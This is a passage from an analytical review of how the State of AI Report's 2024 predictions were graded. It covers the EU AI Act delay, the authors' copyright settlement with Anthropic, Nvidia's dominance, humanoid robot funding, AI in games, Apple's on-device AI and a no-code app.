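The second half, about lawmakers' worries, is harder to judge. The Commission justified the delay largely on practical grounds, arguing that companies could not reasonably follow the rules without the technical standards for showing compliance, which were late. Lawmakers could accept that argument and still believe the rules were right. The Commission also wanted to simplify regulation and make Europe more competitive, which is closer to admitting that the EU had gone too far. Kristersson's request shows that at least one national leader had such worries before the delay, but not that they caused it. The late standards might have forced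 a delay anyway.

The same amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that use AI to create fake nude images of real people without their consent and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. It delayed many duties but did not drop them, so "softer" describes the timetable better than the law as a whole.

### Training data

The training data prediction was graded correct based on Anthropic's settlement with authors and OpenAI's paid partnerships with publishers. The settlement was a major event, but neither is good evidence that labs changed how they collect data after cases began reaching trial, which the prediction required.

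#### The authors' case against Anthropic

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024, about two months before the forecast. They accused the company of infringing their copyright by copying their books to train its Claude models. Anthropic argued that this was fair use, which under US law allows some copying without permission.

Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training a model on the books was fair use because it used them to create something very different. He ruled that buying printed books and scanning them was also fair use, but downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. He ordered a trial over the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded.

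In July, Alsup allowed the authors to represent a large class of copyright holders, which greatly increased the possible cost to Anthropic. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for willful infringement. Damages for the roughly 480,000 works eventually covered by the settlement could therefore have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. The trial was due to start in December 2025, but in August the two sides announced a settlement of $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. A judge gave it final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

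#### Did labs change what they collect?

The settlement required Anthropic to pay for past conduct and destroy the pirated files. It did not give the company a license for future training or set rules for how it should obtain books afterward. Destroying the files only indirectly changes how Anthropic collects data.

Anthropic had made the more important change earlier. According to Alsup's ruling, the company downloaded pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and later became less keen on using them "for legal reasons". In February 2024, it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain books by other means. Anthropic then bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. This is the kind of change the forecasters had in mind, and legal risk helped cause it, but it began six months before the authors sued and eight months before the prediction.

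OpenAI's content partnerships also began before the forecast. The company signed agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and with the Financial Times and News Corp in the first half of 2024. State of AI Report had already graded a 2022 prediction about paying for training data as a hit because OpenAI had secured a six-year license from Shutterstock, a stock image company. More deals followed during the forecast window, including OpenAI's with The Washington Post and Amazon's with The New York Times, both in spring 2025, but these continued an existing practice. Some also had little to do with training. The Washington Post agreement, for example, was mainly about showing summaries and links in ChatGPT's answers.

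Two developments in the summer of 2025 are better evidence of change. The copyright chapter of the EU code commits companies that sign it to obey websites' instructions to automated crawlers and to avoid sites known for piracy. Several frontier labs accepted these terms because of European legislation, not because of a trial. In August, Anthropic announced that it would train on conversations from its consumer apps unless users opted out. That was a meaningful change to data collection, but it meant collecting more data, and there is no sign that the court cases caused it.

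#### Did cases reach trial?

Whether cases had begun "reaching trial" depends on how literally one reads the phrase. The authors' case came close and produced a major ruling from Alsup, but it settled before trial. Another case did go to trial during the forecast period, when Getty Images, a photo agency, took the image-generation company Stability AI to the High Court in London in June 2025. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial, so the case put little pressure on other companies to change how they gathered data.

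A partial would have been a better grade, since the forecasters were right that legal pressure would matter but wrong about the order of events. The approaching trial plausibly pushed Anthropic into paying, and the payment plausibly showed other labs the risk of using pirated books, which may have affected decisions they have not disclosed. But the prediction was about changes that labs "implement", and the clearest one came too early.

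## Were the forecasts on Nvidia, humanoid robots, Apple, apps and games right?

The grades for Nvidia, humanoid robots and games are right, and grading the Apple forecast as a miss is slightly harsh. The hit grade for the forecast about an app made by someone who can't code is unsupported, because the app cited as evidence went viral in July 2022, more than two years before the forecast.

### Nvidia

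The State of AI Report 2024 predicted that challengers would fail to make "any meaningful dent" in Nvidia's market position. A dent could mean lost market share, lower prices or big customers buying elsewhere. Benaich and Chalmers thought that only regulation, supply problems or a change in how researchers build AI could threaten the company. They noted that Google, Meta and OpenAI were working on their own chips, but not yet for the most demanding work.

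As evidence, Air Street Press said when the grades came out that Nvidia "still rules research" and that an investor would have made 12 times their money by buying its shares, compared with twice their money by backing its challengers.

The research claim comes from a count of AI papers that name the chips they used. The table combines two Air Street Press publications, *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024* and *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Some figures are calculated from the published totals and growth rates, and the 2026 figures are projections from papers published up to 1 June.

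| Papers naming chips from | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 44,389 | about 40,300 | 44,715 |
| Apple | 604 | 741 | 998 |
| AMD | 264 | 251 | 472 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910) | 87 | 137 | 213 |
| Nvidia's share of all tracked chips | 91% | about 90% | about 91% |

Nvidia's share barely moved, though it could have fallen. Benaich reported in 2024 that Nvidia led its peers elevenfold, down from 19 times the year before.

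But counting papers is a poor way to measure a market. A paper that used one gaming card counts as much as one that used thousands of data center chips. The biggest AI companies publish little of their best work, and researchers who rent a model over the internet often don't know which chips it runs on. Air Street Press acknowledges this problem. Mentions of Google's TPU chips are on course to fall 7% in 2026, even though Google trains some of the world's best models on them.

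The investment comparison is even weaker evidence about the forecast period. In the 2024 version, Benaich calculated what the $6 billion invested in challengers since 2016 would be worth if it had bought Nvidia shares on the same days instead. The shares would have been worth $120 billion by 9 October 2024, compared with $31 billion for the stakes in challengers. Most of that gain came before the forecast. The comparison also leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD, which are more serious rivals than any startup, and relies on startup valuations that can be months or years old. The multiples fell from 20 for Nvidia and 5 for the challengers in 2024 to 12 and 2 a year later, although Nvidia's share price had risen by more than 40%. The inputs must therefore have changed, perhaps because the new version included more recent investments.

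Sales are better evidence. In one quarter in mid-2024, Nvidia's data center business took in $26.3 billion and AMD's took in $2.8 billion. A year later the figures were $41.1 billion and $3.2 billion, so Nvidia went from selling about 9 times as much as its closest conventional rival to about 13 times as much. AMD's figures include ordinary server processors, so they overstate its AI chip sales, though US export rules also hurt its sales to China in 2025. Most analysts put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market between 80% and somewhat over 90%, depending partly on how they treated the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centers.

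Nvidia had many challengers. Peddie (2025), in *Jon Peddie Research publishes Q2’25 AI Processors Market Development report*, counted 115 companies making or planning AI processors, 96 of them startups.

#### The DeepSeek sell-off

Nvidia's worst day in the forecast period was 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. Its shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. The cause was investors' fear that AI companies would need fewer chips if DeepSeek could train a strong model cheaply, rather than competition from rival chips.

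That would have hurt Nvidia without making the forecast wrong, because DeepSeek was a customer rather than a challenger. The fear faded quickly, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Air Street Press called the panic overblown and argued that cheaper training leads companies to train more models and buy more chips. This is the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its total use.

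#### The AMD and Google deals

The best evidence against the hit came on 6 October 2025, three days before the grading, when OpenAI agreed to buy AMD chips that would draw six gigawatts of power. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD if the two companies met certain targets. On 23 October, two weeks after the grading, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs.

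Neither deal changes the grade, because Anthropic's came too late and AMD was not due to deliver the first gigawatt until the second half of 2026. TBPN Digest's *Nathan Benaich on the State of AI* (2025), a summary of an interview from the week after the grading, presents OpenAI's AMD deal and Anthropic's use of Amazon's chips as attempts to weaken Nvidia's pricing power. It adds that building real alternatives still takes a lot of engineering.

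By July 2026, a dent in Nvidia's position was easier to see in contracts than in research papers. Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts of computing capacity in OpenAI's publicly disclosed contracts. Nvidia was to supply 10 of these, AMD 6, and Broadcom another 10 using chips designed for OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosed contracts totaled 6 gigawatts, only one of them from Nvidia. Most of this capacity did not exist yet, and Nvidia remained OpenAI's largest single supplier. But if AI companies keep spreading their orders this way, the same forecast will be much riskier in future years.

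In December 2025, Nvidia also paid to license technology from a challenger, Groq, the startup whose chips appear in the most papers, and hired its founder. Air Street Press calls the deal an acquisition, although Groq formally remained a separate company. In the 2026 edition, Benaich described Nvidia as approaching a market value of $6 trillion.

### Humanoid robots

The forecasters expected investment in humanoids to "trail off" because companies would struggle to find customers who needed them. An Air Street Press essay published soon after the 2024 deck explained why. Humanoid robots did much worse in practice than in their makers' impressive videos, and the Tesla robots that served beer at a company event were not acting autonomously. A buyer would pay a lot upfront for a machine that was slower and less reliable than a person. Cheaper robots without a human shape could already do most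 warehouse jobs.

The essay disclosed that Air Street had invested in Sereact, which makes AI software for robot arms in warehouses. The firm therefore had a financial stake in an alternative to humanoids, though its doubts about humanoids were common at the time.

The essay also compared humanoids with self-driving cars, where companies had promised breakthroughs every year and kept falling short. The comparison was a reasonable argument against the robots, but it gave the forecast little support. Waymo needed fifteen years and more than $10 billion to get going, according to the essay. Investors kept funding self-driving cars for a long time without a working business, and they did the same with humanoids.

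#### How much funding grew

State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* attributes the scorecard's funding figures of $1.4 billion in 2024 and $3 billion in 2025 to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Global Robotics Industry Funding Report 2025* (2025), which covers more than 17,500 companies. The State of AI Report team published the grade in October, so the 2025 figure probably excludes the last months of the year.

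The venture firm F-Prime tracks a slightly different category and found a similar rise. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2025* (2025) put investment in humanoids and general-purpose robot software at $1.8 billion in 2024, about two-thirds of it for humanoids. That figure excludes Asia, and therefore China's many humanoid makers. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that F-Prime later estimated investment in "general purpose robotics", which includes humanoids, at $2 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2025.

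The forecast was clearly wrong, even though one company, Figure, accounts for a large part of the total. Figure raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion, 15 times its valuation nineteen months earlier. The post-mortem says that Figure "carries most of the story", but the increase does not depend on it. Figure had also raised $675 million in early 2024. If both totals include its rounds in full, investment in other humanoid companies rose from about $0.7 billion to almost $2 billion, a larger proportional increase than in the total.

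#### Do robots need customers to attract investors?

In the post-mortem, the State of AI Report team argues that it confused whether humanoids will work as a business with whether investors will keep funding the attempt. Investors were paying mainly for a chance to own part of a very large market if AI models made general-purpose robots possible, not for robots already at work. The team still thinks its doubts about the business may prove right.

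The distinction is useful, and the evidence since the grading mostly fits it. In June, Shehadi, Keay and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Insights from the 2025 Global Robotics Industry Funding Report* that the growth in robotics investment was accelerating, especially in areas involving AI. They meant robotics in general, but at least one humanoid maker, Apptronik, had raised another $520 million in February.

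There is much less evidence of useful work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. One full-time employee works about that many hours in seven or eight months. The Chinese company Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but its main customers were in research and education. *Humanoid Robots*, published by the industry's International Federation of Robotics, describes European businesses as cautious about using humanoids in the short to medium term.

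The post-mortem lists the evidence that would settle the question, including whether customers renew after a trial, how often people have to step in, and how much maintenance costs. Companies rarely publish these numbers. Until they do, the claim that the doubts "may still prove directionally right" is hard to test, especially since it has no deadline.

The technology has since improved. Benaich wrote in the 2026 edition that robotics was approaching its "GPT-2 moment", the stage at which language models began to show broad abilities but were not yet very useful. He cited a model from Skild that learned unfamiliar tasks from video demonstrations and scored 66% on the company's own measure, compared with 9% for a similar model that received written instructions. He also named Sereact and other companies in his portfolio as reasons for his optimism.

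### Games

The games prediction required a game "based around" interacting with generative AI to achieve "break-out status". "Break-out status" could mean millions of players, high sales for a small developer, or that people who don't follow games had heard of it.

*Infinite Craft*, a browser game from early 2024, is the kind of hit that could have fulfilled the forecast. Players combine words such as "water" and "fire", and a language model generates the result of each new combination. The game spread widely online and would not work without the model, but it can't count because it came out months before the forecast.

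The candidates from the forecast period and just after it each had plenty of players but used AI as an extra:

| Game | Date | Popularity | Role of generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *inZOI* | March 2025 | A million copies sold in a week; a peak of about 87,000 simultaneous players on the PC store Steam | An optional feature that helps simulated people plan their day |
| *Fortnite* | May 2025 | Already one of the world's biggest games; 14.3 million simultaneous players at an event in November 2024 | A temporary Darth Vader character that players could talk to |
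| *Where Winds Meet* | November 2025 (worldwide) | Nine million players in two weeks | Some minor characters hold open conversations |

*inZOI*, a life simulation game from the South Korean company Krafton, comes closest to meeting both conditions. It was new and sold well, and Krafton promoted its AI features heavily. But the AI characters required a recent Nvidia graphics card, and the game worked without them. People bought it largely as an alternative to *The Sims*.

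The Darth Vader character in *Fortnite* probably let more people talk with an AI game character than anything before it. Google's Gemini generated its replies, and software from ElevenLabs imitated the voice of the late actor James Earl Jones. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, had to correct it. The episode drew attention to AI in games, but *Fortnite* had been a break-out success since 2017 for other reasons.

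*Where Winds Meet*, a martial arts game published by NetEase, came out in China in December 2024 and in most of the world a month after the grading. Its release date alone doesn't rule it out, but its AI conversations are a small part of a very large game, so a miss is the right grade.

The forecasters made a more ambitious prediction in their next list, that a "real-time generative video game", in which a model creates the world as the player moves through it, would be the year's most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. This was much easier to check, and it was clearly wrong. According to the State of AI Report scorecard, the five most-watched games from January to the start of September 2026 were *League of Legends*, *Counter-Strike*, *GTA V*, *Valorant* and *World of Warcraft*, all released in 2020 or earlier.

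The technology was not close to ready when they made that prediction. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, could generate a world for a user to explore in real time, but it stayed consistent for only a few minutes. Popular games on Twitch keep viewers interested for years, usually through competition under fixed rules, and a world that changes unpredictably is badly suited to that. Benaich invests in this area through Odyssey, whose model learns controls for games, robots and cars. His optimism may have come partly from seeing the technology firsthand.

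### Apple

State of AI Report predicted that strong results from Apple's research would speed up the spread of AI that runs on people's own devices. The team explains in *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* that it saw good papers from Apple on small, efficient models and assumed good products would follow. Apple also had its own chips, about two billion devices in use and a reputation for privacy, but it delayed its improved Siri assistant until 2026.

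On-device AI did spread, mainly through small open-weight models from developers other than Apple. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The team also thinks it underestimated how much a good assistant depends on very large models, which Apple did not have.

In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. According to the post-mortem, Apple confirmed it would pay about $1 billion a year, but the companies' joint statement gave no price. The figure comes from earlier press reports. The deal is also weak evidence for the grade, because it came three months after the forecast period ended and largely concerns models too big to run on a phone.

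Apple's hardware did contribute to the trend. The number of papers mentioning Apple chips rose by 23% in 2025 and is on course to rise by another 35% in 2026, which Air Street Press attributes to people running models on their own computers. In June 2025, Apple also let app developers use the language model built into its devices. A grade of partly correct would therefore have been defensible, but the prediction specified Apple's research, and there is little sign that this research drove other companies' work.

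### An app by someone who can't code

Benaich and Chalmers predicted that an app or website made "solely by someone with no coding ability" would go viral. Chatbots were then just starting to build simple programs on request, and their 2024 deck showed two chatbots producing a playable version of Minesweeper from a single prompt. A year later, the team graded the prediction correct because of Formula Bot, a website that turns plain-English descriptions into Excel formulas.

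Formula Bot meets most of the description. Its creator, David Bressler, worked in data analytics and built the site with Bubble without writing any code. The problem is when it went viral:

- **May to July 2022:** In *I Turned My Side Project into A $26K/Month SaaS Tool*, Bressler recalls starting the project on paternity leave in May and discovering Bubble in July. He shared a simple version on Reddit, where it quickly took off.
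- **25 July 2022:** MacCormick (2022), in *An Excel Formula Bot*, reviewed the tool after reading about it in a newsletter.
- **2 September 2022:** Bressler launched the full site. Product Hunt's *Excelformulabot.com* (2022) already claimed more than 300,000 users.
- **About December 2022:** He told No Code MBA, a site that teaches people to build apps without code, that revenue had passed $30,000 in the three months since launch. The interview appears in *Growing Excelformulabot to $30,000 in just 3 months*.

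The published reason for the grade includes two figures, 100,000 visitors overnight and $30,000 in three months. Both appear in No Code MBA's *No code success story*, an article from September 2023, more than a year before the prediction.

A case study by Bubble (2025) may explain the mistake. It came out in April 2025, in the middle of the forecast period, and reported that Formula Bot had reached a million users. It also dated Bressler's paternity leave to 2023, but the 2022 review and launch page show that this is wrong. Even 2023 would have been too early for the forecast. By 2025, Bressler was also paying two developers to work on the site, so the later growth was not solely his work.

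The prediction should not count as a hit unless the team can point to an app other than Formula Bot, the only one cited in the published reason. A hit needs a named app, a creator who couldn't code, and evidence that the app went viral after 10 October 2024. The prediction could still have come true. Tools such as Lovable and Bolt, which build an app from a written description, became very popular in 2025, and it would be surprising if none of their users had made something that spread widely.
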